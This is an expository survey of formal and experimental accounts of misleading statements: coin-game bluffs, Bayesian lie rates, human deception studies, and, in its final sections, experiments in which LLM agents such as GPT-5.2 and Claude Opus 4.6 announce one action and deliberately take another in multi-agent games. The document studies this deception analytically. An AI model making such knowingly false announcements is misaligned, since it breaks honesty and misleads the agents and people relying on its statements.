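The table below shows whether, on each of the four accounts, the statement in each of six cases misleads the hearer about the matter it concerns. On the logical account, he is misled if he ends up with a false belief. On the equilibrium account, he is misled if he errs because he misjudges the speaker's strategy. On the comparative account, he is misled if another message would have left him closer to the truth, and on the signalling account, if he is further from the truth than before. The verdicts follow from the definitions,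 though no single author gives all of them.

| Case | Logical | Equilibrium | Comparative | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lie that the hearer believes ("Voltswagen") | yes | unclear | yes | yes |
| A bluff in the coin game | no | no | yes | yes |
| Exaggeration that everyone corrects for (the test scores) | no | no | no | no |
| An announcement that the hearer ignores | no | no | no | no |
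| A bald-faced lie (the student and the dean) | unclear | no | no | no |
| A true but partial disclosure (the phone battery) | no | unclear | yes | no |

The equilibrium account gives no clear answer about "Voltswagen" because reporters who thought companies never send out hoaxes were wrong about the speaker's strategy, while those who allowed for the occasional hoax were not. Similarly, in the battery case, a buyer who assumes the seller has told him everything she knows is wrong about her strategy, but one who allows for sellers withholding information need not be. Sobel points out that partial disclosure can be the only equilibrium, for instance when buyers cannot be sure that the seller is informed.

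The logical account doesn't determine how the dean would respond, because it allows for several kinds of hearer. A credulous dean would come to believe everything, including that the student is innocent, while a sceptical one would reject the denial.

Even for exaggerated test scores, the answer "no" doesn't follow automatically on the logical account. The manipulative update would leave an employer believing the inflated score of 33. To avoid this, we need an event model in which applicants claim 33 only if they scored 31.

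### One occasion or many

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues say that nobody is duped in the coin game because the players look beyond a single round. This is the best argument for judging by averages. If a forecaster gives a 75% chance of rain on many days and a quarter of them stay dry, she has made no mistake, and it would be odd to say that she misled people on the dry days. Player *b* is in the same position as her audience. Three quarters of the "heads" announcements he hears are true, so no credence in heads other than 75% would serve him better over the long run. Martínez would go further and judge the whole arrangement between speaker and hearer rather than any single signal.

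But the forecaster does not know which days will stay dry, whereas *a* has seen the coin. She says "heads" on this tails because of what it may lead *b* to do in this round. Sobel accepts that a rational hearer is not deceived "on average", but holds that the speaker still deceives him on some occasions. Being right on average also does little for people who hear only one statement. If a thousand patients each see a different doctor once, the good luck of some does not make up for the losses of others.

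It is also unclear which average to use. Suppose that a third of players bluff on every tails and the rest never bluff. Players as a whole then bluff on a third of tails, so a hearer who meets a random player should again have a credence of 3/4 after "heads". But if his opponent is a habitual bluffer, that rate is wrong for her. Her "heads" carries no information, and someone who knew that she always bluffs on tails would stay at 1/2.

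McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, uses this gap to define deception. As Fallis and Lewis state the definition, a sender misuses a signal if receivers who know only how the average sender behaves give the actual state a lower probability, and some false state a higher one, than they would if they knew her own strategy. She deceives them if she also benefits. On this definition, the habitual bluffer deceives *b*. If every player instead bluffed on a random third of tails, none of them would deceive anybody, although *b* would hear the same word and have the same credence.

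Fallis and Lewis object that a whole population can adopt a misleading strategy, in which case no one departs from the average. They also show that misusing a signal doesn't always mislead. Suppose a signal from the average sender moves the probabilities of three equally likely states to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. A rogue sender uses it only in the first two states, so her signal should move the probabilities to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. When she sends it in the first state, she misuses it, but receivers still end up closer to the truth than they were before.

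A hearer is right to use averages when deciding how far to trust a speaker, but they are a poor way to judge whether one statement misled him. The answer would change with the group we average over, even if the statement and his reaction to it stayed the same.

### Belief or credence

A credence of 3/4 in heads is not a false belief when the coin shows tails. Player *b* expects to see tails one time in four, so when he uncovers the coin he has no belief to retract. This is an advantage of the all-or-nothing view, because if lowering someone's credence in a truth always counted as misleading them, a person who carried an umbrella on a dry day would slightly mislead everyone who saw him.

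However, people often act on claims they do not believe outright. In an example from Fallis and Lewis, a big bet at poker creates enough doubt to make an opponent fold, without convincing him that you have a strong hand. Similarly, in the coin game, player *b* passes on one of *a*'s three bluffs and gives up a pot he would have won, without believing that the coin shows heads.

One compromise is to say that a hearer believes a claim when his credence in it reaches some threshold, say 0.9. If *a* bluffs on one tails in nine, *b*'s credence in heads after she says "heads" is exactly 0.9, so her bluffs give him false beliefs. If she bluffs on one tails in eight, his credence is about 0.89, so he doesn't form the belief. It is hard to see why such a small difference should decide whether she misleads him. The only threshold that affects how *b* should play is 3/4, and it depends on the stakes.

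Credences therefore work better for analysing the bluff, but they can give conflicting answers when there are more than two possibilities. By the usual measures, the phone buyer's credences become more accurate. But the battery life he expects on average rises from 5.5 hours to 7.5, when the true figure is 6. If he decides by that number, "at least 5 hours" has taken him further from the truth, and the last "no" in the table becomes a "yes".

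### Closer to the truth than what?

Two theorists who both use credences and look at a single occasion can still compare the hearer's new credence with different things. The next table gives the hearer's credence in the truth in three cases.

| Statement | Before it | After it | After the best other message | If he knew what the speaker knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" when the coin shows tails | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
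| "heads" when the coin shows heads | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1 |
| "at least 5 hours" for a 6-hour battery | 1/10 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |

The bluff, the case that divides the four accounts most evenly, leaves *b* worse off by all three measures. The measures give different results for the other two cases.

Comparing the hearer's belief with what the speaker knows is an appealingly simple standard. People usually ask a question to learn what the other person knows, and this standard does not depend on the hearer's earlier opinions or on what else he might have believed. But by this standard, *a* misleads *b* even when she truthfully announces "heads", because he doubts her and she cannot remove the doubt. Sobel rejects such a test as too broad. He considers it essential that a speaker can always avoid deceiving, and here she could not.

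Comparing a hearer's new belief with his old one separates the statement's effect from what he already thought. It also fits the common view that a seller who tells you something useful has not misled you merely by leaving something out. But the hearer's old belief may differ from what he would have thought if the speaker had said nothing. A phone seller who will not discuss the battery gives buyers a reason to expect a bad one, and a student who says nothing when the dean asks about cheating gives the dean a reason to suspect him. Sobel allows for this by treating silence as one more message. If silence would leave the hearer's beliefs unchanged, a statement that takes him further from the truth also counts as deceptive on Sobel's test. But silence itself counts as deceptive if the speaker could have brought him closer to the truth by speaking.

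One reason to compare a message with the others the speaker could have sent is that she chose it over them. A reader of *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives the example of fireflies. A predator's flash makes males that are used to the mimicry somewhat more wary, but any other flash would have alerted them far more, and the predator copied the one that mates use. Comparing the males' probabilities after the flash with those before it doesn't show this. Sobel's measure is hard to apply outside a model, though, because we often have to guess how the hearer would have reacted to messages he never received.

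The natural way to measure a statement's effect on the hearer is to compare his belief after hearing it with his belief before, at least where silence would have told him nothing. If we want to judge what the speaker did, it is better to compare the statement with the other messages the speaker could have sent.

### An assumed lie rate

Adding probabilities removes some of these disagreements. Suppose *a* announces "heads" on every heads. Let *q* be *b*'s credence in heads before she speaks (it stood for something else in the discussion of the equilibrium), and let *r* be the lie rate that he assumes, which may differ from her real one. By Bayes' rule,

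credence in heads after "heads" = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*).

With a fair coin, *q* is 1/2.

| Lie rate *b* assumes | His credence after "heads" | What he is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | believing every announcement |
| 1/10 | 0.91 | allowing for a few lies |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | matching *a*'s equilibrium strategy |
| 1 | 0.50 | ignoring the announcement |

On this scale, the logicians' manipulative update corresponds to an assumed lie rate of 0, and their model of the game leaves *b* in the same position as a rate of 1 would. The bluff falls between these extremes, so neither treatment of lying fits it.

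The formula also covers a hearer who was already certain of the opposite. If *q* and *r* are both 0, it gives 0/0, which is undefined. This corresponds to the case of the hearer whose beliefs become inconsistent. If he allows for any chance of a lie, the result is 0, and he rejects the statement. So the dean can cope with the student's denial without any special logic, as long as he assumes that guilty students sometimes lie.

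Suppose that *a* really lies on one third of tails, but *b* assumes one tenth. After hearing "heads", *b* has a credence of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, which is 0.41 higher than before. None of the authors discussed so far splits this rise into parts, but the formula makes it easy. A calibrated hearer would have gone from 0.50 to 0.75, so 0.25 of the rise would have occurred even if *b* had known how often *a* lies. The remaining 0.16 comes from *b* underestimating how often *a* lies.

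When the coin shows tails, the accounts differ over which of these numbers matter. Equilibrium theorists count only the 0.16 as a false belief about the coin. On the signalling account, the whole rise of 0.41 moves *b* away from the truth. On the comparative account, the gap is 0.91, since an honest "tails" would have lowered his credence in heads to 0. On the logical account, there is no false belief unless a credence of 0.91 is high enough to count as belief.

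The equilibrium theorists have good reason to single out their part, because it does not average out. Over many rounds, a calibrated hearer's credence in heads averages 0.50. *b* hears "heads" in two thirds of the rounds, so his credence averages 2/3 · 0.91 ≈ 0.61, and he is too optimistic about *a*'s coin overall.

At 0.91 he always passes. His mistake doesn't increase his losses while *a* bluffs on a third of tails, because he would lose the same amount by challenging. But if she notices, she can exploit him as she would a credulous hearer, by bluffing on every tails. The correct credence after "heads" is then 1/2, so his is 0.41 too high, entirely because he misjudges her.

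The split depends on the scale, so it doesn't show how to divide the blame. *b*'s odds are 1 to 1 before the announcement and 10 to 1 after it. A calibrated hearer would reach 3 to 1, a factor of 3, and misjudging *a* adds a further factor of 3⅓. On this scale, the misjudgement accounts for slightly more than half of the change.

### Logics with probabilities

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues ended their analysis of the coin game by asking for a logic with probabilistic updates. *Dynamic Update with Probabilities* (van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi, 2006) supplies one. It gives each pair of an old world and an event a probability proportional to the product of three numbers: the probability of the old world, how often the event happens in such a world, and the probability the hearer assigns to having observed that event. If *b* hears *a* clearly, only the first two matter, and the result is the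 formula above.

One of their examples has the same structure as the coin game. A parent thinks it equally likely that three-year-old Mary did or didn't take a cookie. If she took it, she will admit it with probability 0.3 and deny it with probability 0.7. If she didn't, she will deny it. A clear denial would therefore raise the parent's credence in her innocence from 0.5 to 1/1.7, or about 0.59.

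But Mary mumbles, and the parent thinks there is a 0.8 chance that she said yes. The three possibilities then have these probabilities:

| What happened | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| She took it and said yes | 0.5 · 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.12 | 12/29 |
| She took it and said no | 0.5 · 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.07 | 7/29 |
| She did not take it and said no | 0.5 · 1 · 0.2 = 0.10 | 10/29 |

The parent's credence that she took the cookie is now 19/29, or about 0.66, which includes a 7/29 chance that she has just lied about it.

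Van Benthem and colleagues let hearers differ in their estimates of how often a speaker lies, and remark that parents tend to rate their children's truthfulness differently from everyone else. If Mary's father thinks she would lie about a cookie only one time in ten, a clear denial raises his credence in her innocence from 0.5 to 0.91. If he knew how often she lies, it would rise only to 0.59. He makes the same assumption as the trusting *b*, but Mary lies more often than *a* does, so 0.32 of the 0.41 rise comes from misjudging her.

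A hearer may also be unsure what kind of speaker he faces, and can learn this from what she says. Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi (2008), in a later version of *Dynamic Update with Probabilities*, suggest treating the type of speaker and her statement as a single event. In the population where a third of players always bluff, *b*'s possibilities after "heads" are an honest player with heads (probability 1/2), a habitual bluffer with heads (1/4) and a habitual bluffer with tails (1/4). His credence in heads is again 3/4, but he now also thinks it as likely as not that she is a habitual bluffer. If he challenges her and uncovers tails, he knows that she is one. If she ever announces "tails", he knows that she is honest. With experience, he can therefore judge this player by her own habits rather than the average player's, provided that players do not change their habits.

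These logics can be used to calculate what a hearer should believe at a given rate of lying, but they do not explain where that rate comes from. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues acknowledge that adding probabilities would not settle how to derive the equilibrium. They propose letting simulated players repeat the game and update their probabilities until the probabilities stop changing.

A hearer may also know the rate of lying but fail to use it properly. In the 2006 version, van Benthem and colleagues let agents give each of the three probabilities a weight between 0 and 1, which they apply as an exponent. Suppose *b* knows that *a* lies on a third of tails but gives this probability a weight of only 1/2. He then calculates with √(1/3) ≈ 0.58 instead of 1/3, and his credence after "heads" is 0.63 instead of 0.75. Van Benthem and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to discount solid knowledge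 of how a process works. Such discounting is bad advice, but it is quite plausible as a description of someone who knows the odds and makes too little use of them. Each bluff misleads such a hearer less than it would a calibrated one, but he also learns less from each honest "heads".

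## How far people discount what interested speakers say

How much a lie changes a hearer's belief depends on the lie rate he assumes, and none of the four accounts predicts what rate real people assume. Few experimenters have asked hearers directly. Most have recorded only whether hearers act on what a speaker tells them, which reveals less about belief than one might expect.

### The standard experiment

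Much of the evidence comes from a game that the economist Uri Gneezy published in 2005. The hearer chooses between option A and option B, and his choice determines how much money he and the speaker each get. Only the speaker knows the amounts. Before he chooses, she sends him one of two messages: "Option A will earn you more money than Option B", or the same sentence with the letters swapped. He never learns what the other option would have paid, so he cannot find out whether she lied.

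Option A is always better for the hearer and option B for the speaker. Gneezy used three sets of payoffs, and *Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) summarises his results. Two later studies used Gneezy's payoffs in other currencies. Sutter (2007, *Deception through telling the truth?!*) ran the game with 285 pairs in a German laboratory, and Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024, *Who's the deceiver?*) ran it online with 593 pairs of Americans.

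| What B changes, compared with A | Lies, Gneezy | Lies, Sutter | Lies, Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| speaker gains 1, hearer loses 1 | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| speaker gains 1, hearer loses 10 | 17% | 35% | 35% |
| speaker gains 10, hearer loses 10 | 52% | 59% | 60% |
| **Hearers who followed the message** | about 80% | 72% | 87% |

Most hearers did what the message recommended. A hearer has no other information, so he should follow the message if he thinks it even slightly more likely to be true than false. Hearers with credences of 0.51 and 0.99 will make the same choice, so following the message doesn't show that a hearer is gullible. Following was also reasonable given how these speakers behaved. Averaged over the three sets of payoffs, about 65% of messages were true in Gneezy's experiment, 54% in Sutter's and 51% in the online one.

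The game is also a limited test of how people treat interested speakers, because the experimenters did not tell hearers that the speaker would gain by lying. For all a hearer knew, the same option might be best for both of them.

Gneezy also let some people choose an option themselves instead of sending a message. He carried out their choice with 80% probability, to match the chance that a hearer would follow a message. Under the three sets of payoffs, 66%, 42% and 91% of them chose option B, 25 to 39 percentage points more than the share who lied to get it. Many people will therefore take money at somebody else's expense but will not lie for it, so a hearer can reasonably expect some honesty from a stranger.

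### What hearers believed

Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues asked their hearers how many speakers out of 100 had told the truth. The average answer was about two thirds, but only 51% had. This is direct evidence about belief, and it lets us repeat the coin game calculation with real people.

Before the message, a hearer has no reason to favour either option, so his credence that B is better for him is 1/2. If he judges his own speaker as he judged speakers in general, a message recommending B raises that credence to about 2/3. If he had known how often these speakers lied, his credence would have stayed at almost exactly 1/2, so nearly all of the rise comes from misjudging them. The false messages therefore misled the average hearer even by the equilibrium theorists' strict standard, although a credence of 2/3 is hardly outright belief.

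The experimenters asked hearers whether they thought the messages were true only after the hearers had chosen, and paid nothing for accurate answers. Someone who has just followed a message may want to believe it was true. But the same people also played a second game, in which the speaker's message itself determined the option and the hearer only watched. Hearers had no decision to defend in that game, yet they again thought that about two thirds of the messages were true, when 56% were false.

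*Information Asymmetry and Deception* reports an experiment in which people seeking an investment sent investors messages about the multiplier that would apply to the investment. Of these messages, 66% were false, including some that understated the multiplier, and almost half of the investors believed what they read. The messages made investors more pessimistic if they already knew how likely each multiplier was, and more optimistic if they did not.

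The first result suggests that people can discount too much as well as too little. A calibrated hearer's estimate should not change on average, so investors who became more pessimistic overall must have corrected for more exaggeration than there was. The second result is harder to interpret because investors who did not know the odds may have started with estimates that were too low.

### Telling the truth in order to deceive

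Sutter asked speakers which option they expected the hearer to choose. Depending on the payoffs, between 25% and 32% of speakers told the truth but expected the hearer to pick the other option, B. If they told the truth for that reason, they were trying to deceive him with a double bluff. Sutter therefore proposes counting every speaker who expects the hearer to choose B as a deceiver, whatever she says. This raises the share of deceivers by 20 to 30 percentage points.

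A speaker might also tell the truth because she dislikes lying, even though she expects not to be believed. To distinguish this motive from an intent to mislead, Sutter had 68 pairs of teams play the game and filmed the speaking teams' discussions. Only about a quarter of these teams lied, a lower rate than among individuals. But 37 of the 52 truthful teams expected the other side to choose option B, and in 34 of those 37, somebody argued that the truth would earn them more because the hearers would not believe it.

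Some teams noticed that this reasoning could go on forever. If hearers expect a trick, they will take a true message at face value, so the speakers should lie. But then the hearers should reverse the message, and so on. All the teams that discussed this ended up telling the truth.

Telling the truth in the hope of being doubted worked poorly. The speaking teams thought that 44% of hearers would follow their message, but 59% did. Individual hearers followed 72% of messages. Since a hearer cannot tell which messages are true, a speaker who tried this with an individual had roughly a 28% chance of getting option B, while a liar had a 72% chance. Most speakers who tried this overestimated how suspicious other people are and probably left their hearers better informed.

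Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues also used their second game to uncover motives. In that game the speaker's message decides the outcome, so she has no reason to guess what the hearer will do. Of 68 speakers who had told the truth while predicting disbelief, 27 told the truth again in the second game, so they were probably honest but expected not to be believed. Another 69 speakers had lied and then said they expected the hearer to do the opposite, as if they had been trying to help him. Of these, 51 lied again when a lie was certain to bring them the money, so they had most likely made up that expectation as an excuse. Some speakers who had seemed plainly honest also lied in the second game. With these corrections, the estimated share of speakers who wanted to deceive rises from 49.1% to 62.5%.

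The higher figure may be too high, because a speaker who sends a false message in the second game takes the hearer's money without tricking him into giving it away. Gneezy's comparison shows that many people who would not lie to a hearer will choose the selfish option when the choice is theirs. Someone who told the truth in the first game and lied in the second may have felt that the second lie deceived no one.

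### Exaggerated numbers

Other experimenters have tested Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the speaker wants the hearer to choose a higher number than the hearer would want to choose. These games measure trust better. Hearers know that the speaker has a reason to exaggerate, and because they try to match the true number, their choices show roughly what they believe it is.

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that speakers revealed more than they would in even the most informative equilibrium, and that hearers relied on the messages more than the theory allows. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same kind of behaviour among people in Taiwan. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025) reports that 25 years of experiments confirm the theory's prediction that speakers convey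 less as their interests move away from the hearers'. But speakers tend to add something to the true number instead of using vague grades such as "poor" and "good".

A hearer who knows roughly how much to subtract can still learn plenty from a speaker with a habit like that. Since the speakers were not playing the equilibrium, hearers who relied on messages more than they would in equilibrium were not necessarily making a mistake. Cai and Wang found that both sides earned on average about what the most informative equilibrium predicts. "Excess trust" in this literature usually means more trust than the theory predicts, which may not be more than the speakers deserved. The online experiment tests more directly whether hearers trusted speakers too much, because it compares what hearers believed with how often speakers told the truth.

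### Misleading answers that are true

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied speakers who mislead with true statements. In their most useful experiment, 80 students each played a landowner and negotiated face to face with a buyer. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing, and the students earned more real money for a higher price. They knew that the buyer's firm built housing, but not that he planned a commercial development this time or that he was working for the experimenters.

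The students asked the buyer whether he would use the land commercially. He told some of them the truth and lied to others, saying that he would build housing. He gave the rest a true but evasive answer, along the lines of "We have only ever developed residential property before".

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who then believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price they would accept, in millions |
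|---|---|---|
| the truth | 92% | $53.6 |
| true but misleading | 8% | $46.5 |
| a lie | 3% | $45.2 |

The differences between the last two rows are not statistically significant. The evasive answer worked about as well as the lie, even though the sellers had asked a direct question, got no direct reply and were dealing with a buyer who wanted a low price. The sellers trusted the evasive buyer no less than the honest one until the experimenters revealed his plan. They then thought him much less honest than the honest buyer and about as dishonest as the liar.

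This experiment measured beliefs, but only after the conversation. The sellers may have assumed from the start that a builder of houses would build houses, in which case the evasive answer confirmed a false belief rather than creating one. The results show clearly that another answer would have left the sellers closer to the truth, which is Sobel's test, but not how much either misleading answer changed anyone's beliefs.

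(Other researchers have raised doubts about data in some papers by one of the co-authors, Francesca Gino. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page recording where this paper's data came from, three of the other four authors state that she took no part in collecting the data for this experiment, and the fourth does not know.)

Speakers seem to prefer misleading with true statements to lying. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people online to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start. When the choice was between the truth and an outright lie, 55% lied. When a true but misleading reply replaced the lie, 71% chose it, even though it offered only a 60% chance of a sale and a bonus, compared with 80% for the lie. A hearer who watches only for false statements therefore misses the kind of deception that people are more willing to use.

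### Investors who do and do not correct for bias

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory concerns share analysts like Henry Blodget, whose ratings were consistently generous. In *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) examined trading on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts issued recommendations, using trade size to distinguish large from small investors.

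| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| "strong buy" | bought | bought |
| "buy" | did not react | bought |
| "hold" | sold | did not react |

Large traders treated every recommendation as about one step less favorable than its wording. They discounted it even more if the analyst's firm had underwritten the company's shares, which gave the analyst an extra reason to praise them. Small traders took recommendations literally, even when the analyst had such ties to the company.

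The study measured trades, not beliefs. A small investor might suspect the analyst of bias but not know how far to discount what the analyst says, and finding out may not be worthwhile for somebody with a few thousand dollars in shares. But large traders' behaviour shows that the necessary information was available. The pattern is also close to the assumption in Kartik and colleagues' model that some hearers correct for exaggeration and others do not.

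Experience may not close the gap, even though investors can stop listening to analysts who turn out to be wrong. In the repeated game in Tergiman and Villeval's *The Way People Lie in Markets* (2023), a hearer can later recognise some lies for certain, while others remain deniable because the speaker might have told the truth and had bad luck. When speakers could build a reputation, they replaced detectable lies with deniable ones. A hearer who counts only the lies he can prove will then think the speaker has improved more than she has, just as player *b* overrates *a* if he counts only the bluffs he catches.

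### Why people trust as much as they do

Part of the answer is that many speakers really are honest when lying would pay. Battigalli and colleagues explain this by guilt. In their model, a speaker feels worse the further the hearer's payoff falls short of what she thinks he expected. Suppose she thinks he expects 10. Leaving him with 5 instead of 6 increases his disappointment by 1, from 4 to 5, and leaving him with 5 instead of 15 increases it by 5, from nothing to 5. If each unit of his disappointment costs her *g*, and she expects him to follow her message, she will lie when

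*g* < 1 if she gains 1 and he loses 1,

*g* < 1/5 if she gains 1 and he loses 10, and

*g* < 2 if she gains 10 and he loses 10.

The second condition is the hardest to meet and the third is the easiest. The lie rates for the sets of payoffs fall in the same order in all three experiments, although the difference between the first two sets was not significant in Sutter's experiment.

On this theory, honesty depends on what the hearer expects. Battigalli and colleagues give the example of the poker player Phil Hellmuth, who told an opponent after a hand that he had held a ten and a jack, when he had held a ten and a six. Hellmuth writes that he never lies outside poker. His opponent presumably did not expect the truth, so the lie did not disappoint anyone. Hearers are therefore right to expect far fewer lies in some settings than in others, and they go wrong when they carry the expectations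 of one setting into another.

This may have happened to the online hearers. They estimated that two thirds of messages were true, which was much too high for the speakers they faced but would have been almost exactly right for Gneezy's speakers.

A correct expectation of honesty cannot explain that error. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues suggest that most hearers accepted the message without considering that it might be false, because it was their only information. This is close to van Ditmarsch's view that people believe by default. Hearers gave the same estimate for both games, which fits this view well, since they apparently did not think about how the speaker's position had changed. But people who believed everything by default would not say that a third of speakers lie. More plausibly, people know that others lie but do not apply that knowledge to a message unless something prompts them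 to.

Limited reasoning about the speaker explains other results better. In the share analyst example, the analyst adds another 10 to her figures each time she thinks a step further about how the investor will correct them. An investor who stops one step before her subtracts too little and so trusts her too much. But until her figures reach the top of the scale, anyone who knows how many steps she has taken can still work out the exact quality from them. This accounts for Cai and Wang's findings that speakers reveal more than they would in equilibrium and that hearers rely on them more. Hsieh and Wang sorted their participants into types by how many such steps they seemed to take.

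The same explanation fits the small investors, who could have asked why an analyst almost never says "sell". It cannot explain much in Gneezy's game, because hearers who do not know the payoffs have little to reason about. Turocy's poker students knew every payoff and still misjudged raises until somebody told them the right frequency. Hearers like these may benefit more from learning how often speakers lie than from advice to think harder about motives.

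Hearers can also be misled if they consider only whether a speaker stands to gain from a lie. Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025) ran cheap-talk games in which the two players' interests sometimes conflicted and sometimes coincided. Speakers deceived hearers even when there was no conflict, and there was more miscommunication than in earlier experiments. The explanation that fits their data is that some speakers would rather lie than let the hearer end up with more money than they do.

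## False announcements among AI agents

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Researchers can turn one into an agent by giving it a goal and letting it exchange messages with other agents and choose actions. They can also have it write down a private plan before it speaks, which shows them more about the speaker than most experiments with people do. Finding out whether another agent believed a false statement takes more work than counting the false statements in a transcript.

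### Intentions, effects and broken promises

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) gave AI researchers a formal version of philosophers' traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing a false belief. Applying this definition requires evidence of what one program intends and what another believes.

By 2025 some researchers judged deception only by its effect on the listener, much as signalling theorists do with fireflies. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measure how far a speaker moves a listener's beliefs away from the truth, whether or not the speaker means to.

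Other researchers look only at the speaker and count broken promises. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told nine models which actions they and the other players had publicly announced in a game, then asked each model what it would actually do. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, with averages ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. But the models did not lie and could not have misled anyone, because the researchers had chosen the announcements and there were no other players. The experiment shows only how readily models abandon a commitment they are told they have made.

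### Five agents and a restaurant bill

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment in which agents wrote their own announcements to one another. The researchers put GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Llama-4-Maverick (Meta) and Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) in groups of five. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it would do and say. The agents then announced their intended actions in turn, and each chose its action privately after seeing all the announcements. Afterwards they saw what everybody had done, rated each other from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5, and received their own ratings in the next round. Each group played ten rounds, and the researchers ran twenty groups for every arrangement of models.

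In one of the six games, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2.

| Orders | Payoff for ordering expensive | Payoff for ordering cheap |
|---|---|---|
| all five cheap | – | 3.00 |
| one expensive, four cheap | 6.80 | 1.80 |
| four expensive, one cheap | 3.20 | −1.80 |
| all five expensive | 2.00 | – |

A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more in enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, but pays only 1.20 of that. The diner gains 3.80 whatever the others order, and each of them pays 1.20 more. So every diner has a reason to order the expensive dish and to want the others to order the cheap one.

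Groups made up of a single model behaved very differently from one another.

| Group | Usual announcement | Usual order | False announcements | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five GPT agents | "cheap" | expensive | 97% | 2.00 |
| five Claude agents | "cheap" in the first round, then mostly "expensive" | expensive | 27% | 2.00 |
| five Llama agents | "expensive" | cheap | 98% | 2.99 |

In nearly all of the GPT agents' false announcements, the agent's private plan was already to announce one order and place another. These announcements therefore appear to be lies, although Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect how the model really reaches its choice. The lies do not seem to have fooled the other GPT agents, who gave each other an average trust rating of 1.17. Their orders alone could not show whether they were fooled, because the expensive meal is the best order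 even for a diner who believes that everybody else will order the cheap one.

In mixed groups, too, neither Claude nor GPT agents gained an advantage over the other. Both announced "cheap" falsely about 90% of the time in the first round, but all the agents ordered expensive in every round and earned 2.00. Shi and colleagues report that by round 3 (the fourth round, since they count from 0) both models announced "expensive" truthfully. This is consistent with the results for groups of one GPT agent and four Claudes, where 21% of the GPT agent's announcements and 10% of the Claudes' were false over the ten rounds. It cannot be true of groups with one Claude and four GPT agents, where the averages were 44% and 66%, because agents who told the truth from the fourth round on could average at most 30%.

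### Was the lone Llama misled?

A single Llama agent did much worse than the GPT or Claude agents it was grouped with. When it announced first, it earned 0.82 a round among four GPT agents, while they earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to a difference in speaking conventions. They think Llama treats an announcement as a commitment, so it orders cheap when the others say they will, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as nonbinding. If so, the false announcements misled Llama, and the case is more like a lie in public life than a bluff in a game whose rules everybody knows.

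But they infer Llama's beliefs from its actions, and that inference is weaker here than it looks. Ordering expensive pays 3.80 more whatever the others do, so believing that the others will order cheap gives Llama no reason to order cheap unless it also wants to return a favour. Llama's trustworthiness ratings for the GPT agents, between about 1.2 and 1.8 out of 5, also count against the inference. In all-Llama groups, the agents announced "expensive" and then ordered cheap, so they were not matching the announcements they heard.

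Messages can also change what models do without giving them any information about their partners. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play simple two-player games repeatedly. The agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages, and 18.9% of the time when they exchanged non-binding messages first. The effect also appeared in games where one action is best whatever the partner does, so a change in behavior after a message is poor evidence of a change in belief.

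The published averages allow a rough test of whether Llama was responding to the announcements. Its payoffs, and those of its companions, imply that the others practically always ordered expensive. Ordering cheap then earns Llama −1.80 instead of 2.00, so an average of 0.82 means that it ordered cheap in about 31% of rounds, and an average of 0.02 means 52%. The paper also gives the share of the others' announcements that were false, which here means "cheap", and how often Llama's order matched an announcement it had heard. Llama's order matches when both are cheap or both are expensive, so

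share matching = 2 · (share with both cheap) + 1 − (share announced cheap) − (share ordered cheap).

For the GPT groups, 0.52 = 2 · (both cheap) + 1 − 0.79 − 0.31, so both were cheap in 31% of cases.

| | Among four GPT agents | Among four Claudes |
|---|---|---|
| Others' announcements that were falsely "cheap" | 79% | 14% |
| Llama's orders that matched an announcement | 52% | 55% |
| Llama ordered cheap | 31% | 52% |
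| Llama ordered cheap when an agent announced "cheap" | 39% | 75% |
| Llama ordered cheap when an agent announced "expensive" | 0% | 48% |

In the GPT groups, this supports Shi and colleagues' explanation. Llama ordered cheap only alongside announcements of "cheap", and even then well under half the time. In the Claude groups, where Llama lost most, about four fifths of the pairings in which it ordered cheap were with a truthful announcement of "expensive", so false announcements can hardly be the main reason for that loss. The calculation is only a guide, because Llama received four announcements each round and they did not always agree. Asking Llama to predict the others' orders, or giving it the same companions without any announcements, would be an easy way to get better evidence.

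Another result does not fit the explanation. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llamas earned 4.38 on average and the GPT agents only 1.53. Those payoffs imply that the GPT agents ordered the cheap option about 90% of the time, though they never did so in all-GPT groups. In another game, where going to a bar is fun only if fewer than half the group goes, a lone Llama earned more than the GPT agents in its group. Shi and colleagues caution against using their rates as estimates for systems in real use, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 already have successors.

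### Promises to volunteer

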